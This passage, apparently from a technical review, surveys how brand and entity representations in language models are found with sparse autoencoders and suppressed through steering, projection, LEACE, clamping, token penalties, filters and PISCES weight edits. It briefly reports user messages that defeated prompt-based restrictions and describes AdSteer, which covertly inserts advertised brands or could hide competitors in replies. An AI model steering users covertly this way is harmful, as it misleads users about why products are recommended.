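Templeton and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that an SAE can isolate a named entity. One feature in their largest SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones include references to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 of the feature's activations matched the proposed meaning, and rated the strong ones as highly consistent.

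The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to more than the English name. It was the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, and it also fired on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

This is good evidence that one direction can represent one entity and influence what the model writes, but weaker evidence that removing the direction would remove the entity. The researchers showed that turning the feature up is enough to bring the bridge into a conversation, but not that the model needs the feature to recall facts about the bridge. They also chose the example because it was easy to interpret, and acknowledged that they had no rigorous measure of how often such features miss relevant text.

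### One entity across several features

The same study shows why a brand might not stay in one feature. The SAE with 1 million features had one feature for San Francisco, the next larger SAE had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. This pattern is called feature splitting. A large SAE might similarly have separate features for Coca-Cola the drink, its share price and its Olympic sponsorship, and removing one would leave the others.

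Splitting may reflect real distinctions in the model, but it can also be an artefact of training the SAE. According to the survey, Makelov and colleagues generated data with exactly two underlying features and found that a random dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best two-feature dictionary. The number of Coca-Cola features in an SAE is therefore not a reliable measure of how many aspects of Coca-Cola the model distinguishes.

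It can also be hard to tell related features apart. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studied Llama-3.1-8B with the SAE family that includes the Coca-Cola feature. They found over 150 features whose descriptions mention coffee, five of them in layer 18 alone. For each of the five, they picked ten terms that should suit its description best, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture. The intended feature responded more strongly than the other four in only two of the five sets.

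Some feature descriptions were wrong. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" also fires on "coffin", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead. A "Morocco" feature fires on "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly about drinks such as wine and coffee, responds to "cup of poison" but not to the word "coffee" alone. The Coca-Cola feature could have any of these faults. It promotes "Col", so it might respond to other words that begin with those letters.

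Ronge and colleagues selected examples and did not measure how common such errors are. They also found features that behaved as described, including one for coffee in layer 18 that worked in German and Japanese. Their results justify testing each feature, but not assuming that most are faulty.

### When a specific feature replaces a general one

A general feature can fail to fire on cases that a more specific feature covers, which researchers call absorption. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a feature for female names stops firing on "Lily" once another feature specialises in "Lily". The general feature still looks correct to anyone who reads the passages that activate it most strongly, because all of them contain female names.

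The sparsity penalty favors combining a general feature with a specific one. Suppose the model has a direction w₁ for "soft drink brand" and a perpendicular direction w₂ for "Coca-Cola", both of length one. A mention of Pepsi produces w₁, and a mention of Coca-Cola produces w₁ + w₂. An SAE that learned these two directions would activate both features for Coca-Cola, with a total penalty of 2λ. If it instead learned a Coca-Cola feature pointing along w₁ + w₂, it could leave the soft-drink feature inactive for Coca-Cola. The reconstruction would be just as good, and the penalty would fall to λ√2, or about 1.41λ.

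Removing the soft-drink feature then makes the model lose the category for Pepsi but not for Coca-Cola. Removing the Coca-Cola feature takes out w₁ as well as w₂, so the model may no longer represent the product as a drink. The financial analyst who wants to hide a company's identity from the model, but not what kind of company it is, would end up hiding both.

The survey describes a case of absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One feature fires on most words that begin with S, but not on "short", which has its own feature. When Chanin and colleagues zeroed the "short" feature, the score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. Across many SAEs, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35 and was higher in larger and sparser SAEs. These rates come from a spelling task with hand-set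 thresholds, so absorption may be more or less common for brands.

Features can also miss relevant text for less clear reasons. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature fired on them. They used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 features that scored well for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters found the missed texts almost as similar to the originals as genuine examples were.

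Six per cent is a small share, so most clearly labelled features pass this test. But average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, which is a problem for finding less famous brands, because only a large SAE is likely to have features for them.

### Brands too rare for a feature

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. As a rule of thumb, an SAE with N live features (those that ever fire) more likely than not has a feature for a concept that occurs at least once per N tokens.

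The Llama SAEs have about 32,000 features per layer. If the rule holds for them, they should include concepts that account for at least one token in 32,000. The Coca-Cola feature fires on one token in 10,000, about three times that threshold. A regional brand that accounts for one token in ten million would need an SAE about 300 times larger. This is a rough estimate, because the rule comes from single words in one model, and names with several tokens may behave differently.

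A model can contain information about a brand even if the sparse autoencoder has no feature for it. Templeton's team note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City. A model could represent a small Danish brewery in a similar way, through features it shares with other breweries and other Danish firms. Suppressing those features would also damage the model's knowledge of those other companies.

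### A different dictionary after each training run

SAE training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The SAEs shared just 30% of their features.

In a larger experiment, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, a more encouraging figure than the earlier 30%. Most features reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did. The gap between the two figures probably has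 several causes, including the smaller model and SAEs and a looser definition of a match, since Paulo and Belrose required the encoder patterns to match as well as the directions.

The features that rarely reappeared fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Their descriptions were also more likely to mention a substring (39% against 11%). Brand features may also be unstable, since the two cola features fire on 0.010% of tokens or fewer, although rates are not strictly comparable across SAEs. No study has retrained these SAEs to see whether the cola features reappear.

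In the same experiment, the unstable features as a group covered much the same region of the model's vector space each time, even though they did not reappear individually. An SAE without a Coca-Cola feature may therefore still capture the brand through a combination of other features. Removing a small group of directions may suppress the brand more dependably than removing a single one.

The features an SAE finds also depend on how much data it was trained on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one common design, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens strictly matched 2.2% of the reference's features, and one trained on 50 million matched 28.9%. Both reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference did, so accurate reconstruction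 does not show that an SAE has found reproducible features.

Two features with the same direction may still be different features. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two SAEs can both reconstruct a model perfectly and have features with identical directions that never fire on the same text. Features that always fire together can also have perpendicular directions. To confirm a Coca-Cola feature in a second SAE, a researcher has to compare the two features' directions, when they fire, and what they do.

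### How to check a candidate brand feature

These problems suggest a procedure for testing a feature such as the one for Coca-Cola:

1. Before looking at any activations, decide what would count as a pass, and collect test passages. They should include "Coca-Cola", "Coke", the brand's Chinese name and descriptions that avoid the name. They should also include Pepsi and other rivals, cola in general, coke the fuel, coca leaves, and words that merely share letters, such as "Colorado".
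2. Measure how often the feature fires on each group.
3. List the other features that fire on Coca-Cola passages, especially where the candidate is silent. This can reveal splitting and absorption.
4. Remove the candidate and see whether the model's answers about Coca-Cola change while its answers about Pepsi do not.
5. Repeat the test with an independently trained SAE.

The second step requires measuring the feature's precision, which is the share of its activations that concern Coca-Cola, and its recall, which is the share of Coca-Cola passages on which it fires. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features this way using Stack Exchange posts that users had already tagged by topic, instead of relying on automated descriptions. High precision with low recall suggests that a feature covers only part of a topic, while low precision with high recall suggests that it covers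 something broader.

A feature's precision can be much higher in a test than in use. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of passages about Coca-Cola and on 0.1% of all others. If half of the test passages are about Coca-Cola, its precision is 99.9%. But if only one passage in 10,000 is about the brand, as might be true of ordinary text, precision drops to about 8%. Suppressing the feature would then mostly affect passages that aren't about Coca-Cola. The test therefore needs a large sample of ordinary text as well as a list of rival brands.

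In the fourth step, the researcher ablates the feature by subtracting f_i × d_i from the residual stream. Any change to the stream might disturb the answer a little, so the result needs a control. Liu and Deng paired each feature that promotes a coherent set of tokens with a control feature that fired at the same position and had a direction of the same length, but promoted no coherent set. Depending on the layer, removing the coherent features changed the score of their top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

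A feature can pass this test and still not be necessary. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 small and found features that each respond to one first name. The prompts had the form "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", with "Mary" as the right answer. Removing a name's feature lowered the model's preference for that name by 0.7, compared with an average lead of 3.73 over the wrong name. With fifteen such features removed at once, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts. The most selective features also tended to have the smallest effect.

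This task may understate what removing a brand feature would do. The answer is already in the prompt, so the model can copy it without knowing anything about Mary, whereas it has to recall where Coca-Cola has its headquarters. But the result shows that even a highly selective feature may not control the model's output. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features mostly still fired on the right names, but removing them had much less effect. A test of a Coca-Cola feature should therefore measure the effect of removing it across several phrasings of each question.

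## How is a located representation switched off while the model runs?

Once researchers have a candidate neuron, direction or feature for a brand, they can switch it off with a few lines of code. The program pauses the model at a chosen layer, changes some numbers in an MLP block or the residual stream, and then runs the remaining layers. Researchers call this steering, whether it strengthens or weakens a concept.

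The arithmetic is simple, but there is little evidence on how well it suppresses a named entity. Most steering experiments add a concept instead of removing one. The few that remove something target countries or general topics, not brands.

### Switching off a neuron

Suppose a neuron with output vector w has an activation of 4 at the word "Nike" and 0.5 on average in ordinary text. There are three common ways to ablate it:

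| Operation | New activation | Change in what the block writes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −4w |
| Mean ablation | 0.5 | −3.5w |
| Negative ablation (× −3) | −12 | −16w |

Mean ablation is often the safer way to remove a contribution. The later layers were trained with this neuron and usually receive about 0.5w from it, so receiving nothing can itself be unusual. Negative ablation, used for the Obama result, changes the block's output four times as much as zero ablation does. It also writes the reverse of w into the stream, and it is unclear what effect the reverse of a brand's direction would have on the later layers.

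### Projecting out a direction

If a brand corresponds to a direction d of length one, projection removes everything along it:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

If the activation is h = (3, 4, 1) and the brand's direction is d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), their dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0 = 5, so the projection of h onto d is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0, 1). A weaker mention of the brand, such as (0.6, 0.8, 1), also becomes (0, 0, 1), so the next layer receives the same input for both. Subtracting twice the projection, the equivalent of negative ablation for a direction, instead gives (−3, −4, 1).

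A simple way to find d is to average the activations on texts that mention the brand and subtract the average on texts that do not. Comparing texts about Nike with ordinary text gives a direction that probably also includes "sportswear" and "company", while comparing them with texts about Adidas and Puma isolates more of what is specific to Nike.

Projecting out d at one layer also does not stop later layers from writing it back into the stream. If a sentence mentions a swoosh and Oregon, a later layer could reconstruct d from those words. To prevent this, an engineer has to repeat the projection at every later layer.

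### What LEACE guarantees

A single direction found by comparing averages may not be the best one to remove. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", offers a method with a mathematical guarantee. The engineer labels a set of activations, for example as "mentions Nike" or "does not". The method then makes the smallest average squared change after which no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the activation vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The guarantee applies to the convex losses normally used to train such classifiers.

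*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

r(x) = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by Σ^−½ rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in every direction. P then projects onto the direction that separates the two labelled groups, and Σ^½ reverses the rescaling. If the activations already vary equally in every direction, the formula reduces to x − ((x − μ)·d)d. This is the earlier projection, except that it sets the component along d to its average value instead of zero.

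The guarantee works because the two groups end up with the same average, but they can still differ in other ways. Suppose half of the Nike mentions lie at −2 along some line and half at 2, while all other text lies at 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE removes nothing, yet the rule "further than 1 from zero" identifies every mention. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates the two groups after LEACE. A language model's layers are non-linear, so they might be able to use information that a linear classifier can't.

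The guarantee also applies to the labelled data as a whole, not necessarily to each part of it. Suppose Nike mentions average 1 unit higher than other text in sports articles and 1 unit lower in financial articles. With equal numbers of both, the overall averages match and the guarantee holds, but a classifier given only financial articles could still pick out Nike. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this overall guarantee from a stricter one that holds within each group of texts, which is the one a financial analyst would need.

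*LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which covers a whole network by applying the method to each layer in turn. Its experiments removed gender information from the embeddings of BERT, an older language model, and part-of-speech information from larger models. Gender and part of speech are broad categories with plenty of labelled examples, unlike a rarely mentioned brand.

### Clamping a feature

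Clamping sets a sparse-autoencoder feature to a fixed value α, whatever its natural activation. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the procedure that Templeton's team used. The researcher replaces feature i's activation with α before the decoder rebuilds the vector x, then adds back the reconstruction error. Everything except feature i cancels out:

x′ = x + (α − f_i)d_i

If a Coca-Cola feature fires at 9, clamping it to 0 subtracts 9d_i, which is ordinary ablation. Clamping it to −5 subtracts 14d_i.

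Adding back the error is important because the later layers would otherwise receive the SAE's imperfect copy of every activation, including those unrelated to Coca-Cola. Some of the damage would then come from the SAE rather than from the loss of the brand.

Clamping a feature to zero changes activations only at tokens where the feature is active. This leaves most text alone, but it also misses any mention of the brand that doesn't activate the feature. Projection changes every activation that has some component along d, whether or not the text concerns the brand.

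### Acting only when the target is present

Clamping a feature to a negative number is riskier because it affects every token. With α = −5, the model would receive −5d_i even in text unrelated to the feature. A conditional intervention avoids this by acting only when the feature is active.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, build a condition into the projection itself. For a direction d of length one, their formula becomes:

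h′ = h − max(0, h·d)d

The vector (3, 4, 1) still becomes (0, 0, 1), but (−3, −4, 1), whose reading along d is −5, stays unchanged. Ordinary projection would turn it into (0, 0, 1) as well, moving it towards the concept.

The team used a method called RePS to train each direction on 72 pairs of replies, one with the concept and one without, rather than taking directions from an existing dictionary. Training rewarded the direction for producing the concept when added and the normal reply when projected out, which prepared it for suppression as well as for steering towards the concept.

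Wu and colleagues tested suppression on Google's Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. RePS matched ordinary training on example texts in the Gemma 2 models and outperformed it in the larger Gemma 3 models. It also withstood user messages meant to bypass the restriction, which defeated suppression by prompt. This is some of the most relevant evidence for a company that wants a chatbot to avoid a topic, since users can contradict an instruction in their messages but have no way to undo the subtraction. However, the targets were concepts such as "terms related to apple trees". A model may also be able to avoid a topic while retaining information about it.

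Conditional suppression also depends on the accuracy of its detector, and for a rare brand most detections may be false alarms. False alarms do less harm with a mild intervention such as projection than with a strong negative clamp.

### Removing a country from the answer

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly tested removing named entities. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital, currency and main language of ten countries. They looked for groups of features across layers rather than one feature per country.

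One method records the five most active SAE features at every token in every layer for each prompt. It links features in adjacent layers whose activations have a correlation above 0.9, and drops features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text. This left about 70 connected groups, or components, per prompt. Only two or three had much effect on the answer, and these usually corresponded to the country or to the relation, such as "capital of".

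The researchers then switched off the country component and recorded the model's most likely next tokens:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| China, capital | Beijing 97% | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10% |
| China, currency | Yuan 80% | Euro 64%, Lira 20% |
| China, language | Mandarin 59%, Chinese 37% | Spanish 49%, English 22% |
| Nigeria, capital | Abuja 85% | New 7.7%, Islamabad 7.3% |
| Nigeria, currency | Naira 93% | Franc 16%, Euro 9.1% |
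| Nigeria, language | English 72% | English 50%, French 31% |

The model still gave the right kind of answer, but its answers no longer reflected which country the question was about. The equivalent for Nike would be placing its headquarters in the wrong state. "English" was still the top answer for Nigeria, perhaps only as a guess. Switching off the relation was less reliable. Without the currency component, "Yuan" was still the top answer for China, at 59%.

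Deng and colleagues also switched off one country and amplified another. The model then answered for the second country 96% of the time. With China switched off and Nigeria amplified, for example, it gave "Abuja" as the capital of China. They reworded the prompts for this test, so the components were not tied to the original phrasing. But a strong enough Nigeria signal might override China even if the China component were still active, so the 96% does not measure how often removal succeeds. It also does not measure whether the model can still answer questions about Japan while the China component is off, as it should if the suppression is specific to China.

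It is unclear whether the search would find such groups for most brands. Countries are among the entities mentioned most often in training text, and the SAEs in this experiment had only about 16,000 features per layer. Even for Spain, the descriptions of the strongest components did not mention the country.

### Turning financial concepts up and down

An operator may want to reduce a concept's influence without eliminating it. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, using Gemma 2 9B and about 2.1 million Reuters news alerts on American companies. They asked the model whether each alert was good or bad for the company's share price, and added a multiple of an SAE feature for positive sentiment to the residual stream.

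Without steering, the model rated 67.6% of the alerts as positive. The share fell smoothly to 58.4% as the multiple was lowered to −100, and rose to 77.4% at +100. Telling the model in the prompt to be more negative reduced the share to between 0% and 0.2%, even at the mildest setting. Turning the feature down also slightly improved a simulated portfolio based on the ratings, raising its Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) from 4.24 to 4.51, while the prompts removed most of the ratings' value.

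The team found that prompts also affect concepts they do not mention. They asked the model to choose between two equally risky projects, worth $12 million and $7 million. As the team prompted for more and more risk aversion, the model eventually chose the $7 million project. Raising an SAE feature for risk aversion never changed the answer. In another test, the prompt's largest effect on an unrelated financial topic was about half its effect on risk aversion.

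Better-written prompts might have narrowed the gap, although the abrupt jumps also occurred with GPT-5.5, a much larger model. For brands, the study suggests that an internal change could reduce a bias in small steps, whereas an instruction to ignore the brand might overcorrect or disturb the model's judgement of the product. But subtracting a fixed multiple of positive sentiment lowers the rating of every company. It does not stop the model from recognising the company in the headline, so it would not solve the analyst's look-ahead problem.

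### Why success at adding a concept does not settle the matter

*AxBench* (2025) is the standard benchmark for comparing steering methods, with 500 concepts per set. A steered model has to answer ordinary instructions while working in an unrelated concept. Another model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero.

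SAEs did badly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that the benchmark had used unsuitable features. They distinguish input features, which detect words in the text, from output features, which make the model write certain words. Amplifying an input feature for "primary" made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, the scores for Gemma 2 9B improved:

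| Method | Concepts from layer 20 | Concepts from layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (a trained change to the activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (a small trained addition to the weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE, original *AxBench* result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, selected features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

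At layer 31, most of the improvement came before any selection, so other differences in the setup must have contributed. The last row also covers only concepts whose features passed the filter, which makes the comparison with the other methods inexact.

Two later replies support the view that the choice of feature matters. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features using human-labelled posts and tuned the strength for each one, which brought SAEs close to LoRA but not to prompting. They still describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in a product than in research. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, 2026) trained 90 SAEs and found only a weak link between how easy an SAE's features are to interpret and how well they steer. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs steered better about 65% of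 the time. Choosing features by how much they change the model's confidence in the next word improved steering by 52.5% over the method of Arad and colleagues.

All of these scores are for adding a concept, and the best-known work on single entities also adds one. A replication of Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration steered Llama-3.1-8B with a feature for the Eiffel Tower. At a strength of 8, the model described itself as a large metal structure when asked "Who are you?", but steering had no obvious effect on its answer to a request for business ideas. At 11, the business ideas mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive gibberish. Over 400 instructions, the steered model scored 0.44 on the same 0-to-2 scale, while a model told to mention the tower scored 1.67.

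Removing a feature may not cause these failures. The best strength for adding the tower was about twice the feature's highest recorded natural activation of 4.77. Clamping the feature to zero subtracts only its natural activation, so it should disturb the model much less.

Redundancy is a different problem, and it affects removal. The replication found 19 features for the Eiffel Tower across seven layers. Steering one good feature was nearly enough to add the tower, and steering eight at once helped only slightly. An engineer might have to switch off all 19 to remove it, plus any others in layers without a published SAE.

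The feature that works best for adding a brand to a model's output may be the wrong one to switch off. Switching off an output feature for Coca-Cola might stop the model from writing "Coke" but leave it able to recognise the drink, whereas switching off an input feature might do the reverse. Arad and colleagues found that output features are most common in the last third of Gemma's layers. The Coca-Cola feature on Neuronpedia is about two-thirds of the way through Llama's layers, so it may have more to do with writing the name than with recognising it.

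Suppressing a concept may need separate tuning from adding it, even when both use the same direction. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains vectors only to add concepts, and notes that extending its method to suppression would require training a separate strength.

### Prompts, token penalties and filters

The simplest alternative is to tell the model not to mention Nike. This requires no access to its internals, and a capable model can also avoid indirect references such as "the firm with the swoosh". But the instruction contains the name, so the model has to represent Nike to follow it. Its learned associations with Nike could still affect which shoe it recommends. A user may also be able to override the instruction, as in the attacks that Wu and colleagues tried.

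A token penalty subtracts a number b from a token's score before the softmax step, which multiplies the token's probability relative to the others by e^−b. Suppose the model gives "Nike" 60%, "Adidas" 20% and everything else 20%. With b = 5, "Nike" falls to about 1% and "Adidas" rises to just under 50%. The penalty shifts the brand's probability to the other tokens without changing the computation that produced the original scores.

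Names with several tokens are harder to penalise. Lowering the probability of "Under" to suppress Under Armour would affect every sentence that needs the word "under". Waiting until the model has written "Under" and then penalising "Armour" is more precise, but may leave the sentence without a sensible ending.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdSteer*, use the same kind of control to insert advertised brands. Their system stores the advertisers' keywords in a tree of tokens and follows the model's output through it:

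1. In the normal state, the system changes nothing and watches for the first token of a keyword.
2. When that token appears, the system waits to see whether the model continues the keyword by itself.
3. If it does and the keyword is still incomplete, the system raises the scores of the tokens that would continue it.
4. The system stops when the keyword is complete, when the model writes something else, or when the accumulated boost has faded.

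A small trained network sets the size of the boost at each step. The list of keyword types, which includes Nike as an example, assigns 3 points for mentioning a brand and 1 for mentioning a product category.

Lin and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-8B on three sets of questions. GPT-5.4-mini rated the replies from 0 to 90 on qualities such as accuracy, trust and whether a user would notice the advertisement. On product searches, the best version averaged 77.6, compared with 59.2 for the best alternative. On general chat questions with room for advertising, it led by only 74.1 to 72.0. The boost cannot fully explain these leads, because it skips the first two tokens of a keyword and so has no effect on short names like "Nike". The system's inputs were also about ten times as long as those of a method that starts from only the user's question (236 tokens against 23 in one set), so the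 prompt probably includes information about the advertisers.

The same tree could also suppress a competitor's name by lowering its scores. Either change would leave the weights as they are, and a user would find it hard to detect from a single reply because the text would read like the model's own recommendation.

An output filter checks text for forbidden strings, either as it appears or once it is finished. It is the most dependable way to keep an exact name out of the output, and the easiest to audit. But it can cut a reply short, as ChatGPT's block on "David Mayer" did in late 2024, instead of completing it another way. A filter can trigger another attempt, but the same model will generate it, with its representation of the brand unchanged.

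### What an internal change could reach

Penalties and filters need a list of every spelling, nickname and translation of a brand's name, but an internal change would not need one if the model's representation of the brand were as general as the Golden Gate Bridge feature or the Obama neuron.

An internal change could also reduce a brand's influence on answers that never name it. Suppose someone asks for the best running shoe and the model describes a cushioned shoe from Oregon. A filter for brand names would miss this answer. If the description came from an active Nike representation, projecting out that representation might stop the model from choosing the shoe.

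An entity is harder to suppress when the prompt describes it instead of naming it. As the "City of Lights" example suggests, a model may connect a description to its entity only in the late layers, so a change in the early layers would miss it. To suppress the entity in both cases, an engineer would probably have to intervene at several layers and on the tokens of both the name and the description.

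None of these experiments compared an internal change with a prompt, a penalty and a filter on the same brand. Such a test would need direct questions, misspellings, descriptions that omit the name, requests for recommendations, and the same questions about a competitor. It would also need a model whose activations are accessible. A company that uses a closed model through an API usually cannot change the model's activations, so it must rely on prompts, filters and whatever token controls the provider offers.

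## Can a name be removed from the weights for good?

An edit to a model's weights, unlike a runtime change, stays in every copy of the file. Several concept erasure methods use such edits to remove whole topics. Some leave small models almost unable to answer questions about golf or *Harry Potter*. But brief retraining usually brings back much of the lost knowledge, even when the retraining text omits the answers. With one method from 2026, retraining brings back much less, but the method also somewhat reduces the model's general ability.

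### How a runtime change becomes a lasting one

Some runtime changes have an exact equivalent in the weights. Because an MLP block writes a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors, projecting a direction d out of that sum gives the same result as projecting it out of every output vector w once and saving the new values:

w′ = w − (w·d)d

To keep d out of the residual stream entirely, the engineer also has to edit the token embeddings and the attention layers, because both write to the stream. This edit removes d whether its reading is positive or negative, so it can't reproduce a rule that removes d only when the reading is positive.

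An edit can also be selective because a neuron's output vector affects the residual stream only while the neuron is active. Editing neurons that respond to Nike therefore changes nothing in text that doesn't activate them. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) see this as an advantage over steering with an SAE at runtime, which also requires extra computation.

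A lasting edit may still be reversible. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and might undo the edit by accident while adapting the model to another task. To check for this, researchers use a relearning test, in which they briefly retrain the edited model on text about the target, after removing sentences that seem to contain answers to the test questions. If the model can then answer those questions again, the edit probably hid the knowledge without destroying it, although the model could have inferred some of the answers from the new text.

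### Training a model to forget

The usual way to erase a concept is to train the model further. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) compares its method with two that do this. One of them, RMU (2024), trains the model until text about the target produces random internal vectors, while neutral text produces the same vectors as before.

*CRISP* (2025) chooses what to suppress more selectively, using an SAE to find features that are more active on text about the target than on other text. It then trains the model to keep those features inactive on text about the target. The training also includes 20 harmless sentences that mention the target, which should help keep the model's output coherent.

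Gur-Arieh's team argues that this kind of fine-tuning changes many weights that have nothing to do with the target, which harms the model's performance on related topics, and that it may leave the weights that hold the knowledge intact. They propose finding those weights first and editing them directly.

### PISCES: changing what neurons write

Their method, PISCES, combines an SAE with an edit to the output vectors of MLP neurons. It has four steps:

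1. The researchers choose two to five tokens that are typical of the concept's Wikipedia article, and a program adds variants and tokens with similar embeddings. For the culture of Greece, "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" grew into a list that included "Athenian" and the German "Griechenland".
2. The program applies the logit lens to every SAE feature and selects those whose strongest tokens overlap with the list. A person then rejects features that are too broad, such as one that covered Italians, Americans and Egyptians as well as Greece. The program also drops any feature whose removal clearly harms general knowledge.
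3. The SAE splits each neuron's output vector into features. This makes sense because the SAE learned from the outputs of MLP blocks, which are sums of these vectors. The program selects the neurons that contain enough of a target feature, relative to the neuron that contains most of it.
4. In each selected neuron, the program sets the target features to a negative value, rebuilds the output vector and saves it.

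Suppose a neuron's output vector contains 6 units of a *Harry Potter* feature and 2 units of "school", and the strongest *Harry Potter* neuron in that layer contains 8. If the threshold is half that maximum, the neuron qualifies for editing. With an edit strength of 10, the program replaces the 6 with −80 and leaves "school" at 2, so the neuron now suppresses *Harry Potter* ten times as strongly as the strongest neuron promoted it before the edit.

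The researchers tried strengths from 4 to 50, so PISCES is always a form of negative ablation, even though they describe it as removing the concept. This may help explain why some of the knowledge returns after retraining. If other parts of the model still hold that knowledge, retraining only has to weaken the edit's effect against it.

The researchers tested the method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, both small models by current standards. They erased eleven concepts one at a time: *Harry Potter*, five general topics such as golf and Ancient Rome, and five sensitive ones such as guns and gambling. OpenAI's o3 wrote the questions, including some on similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for *Harry Potter*. A second model judged the free-form answers.

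The comparison included RMU, as well as ELM, which trains a small addition to the weights, and MEMIT, which edits many individual facts at once. All scores are percentages of the unedited model's score:

| Model | Method | Target questions | Similar topics | Target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 51.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 79.4% |
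| Gemma-2-2B | ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | MEMIT | 16.1% | 38.0% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 93.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 103.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 24.5% | 58.7% | 100.8% |

On Llama, RMU does almost as well as PISCES until the relearning test, when the model regains nearly all of the erased knowledge. On Gemma, MEMIT appears to resist relearning as well as PISCES does, but it also cut the score on similar topics to 38%, so it may have damaged the model too badly for it to relearn. A low score after retraining therefore suggests lasting removal only if the rest of the model still works.

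Results for individual concepts varied widely around the averages. In Gemma, the score for golf fell to 3.8% of its original value but recovered to 76.9%, while the score for *Harry Potter* fell to 4.5% and recovered to only 31.8%. A model that fails almost every question about a target may therefore have lost the knowledge, or may recover it after a short training run.

The method also depends on the SAE having clear features for the concept. Uranium kept 36.8% of its score, and all seven features that the researchers found for it concerned nuclear matters in general rather than uranium specifically. The method usually worked much better on concepts with clear features of their own, such as golf.

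PISCES edits only MLP blocks, although attention heads also hold some links between entities and facts. It also selects features by the words they promote, which is less reliable in early layers. Almost all the entity cells that Yona's team found in Qwen2.5-7B are in those layers. If other models are similar, PISCES could make a model forget facts about a brand without affecting the neurons that recognise its name.

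With this method, erasing ten concepts takes about as much computation as erasing one, because the program has to apply the logit lens to the features only once. RMU takes ten times as much computation for ten concepts as for one. The SAE method could therefore suit a company with a long list of competitors, provided that someone else has already trained the SAEs.

### EMBER: editing the name's first vector

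Suslik and Geva, who both worked on PISCES, later suspected that erased knowledge returns so easily partly because existing methods ignore the token embeddings. If the embedding of "Hogwarts" is still associated with *Harry Potter*, retraining starts with some of the knowledge already in place.

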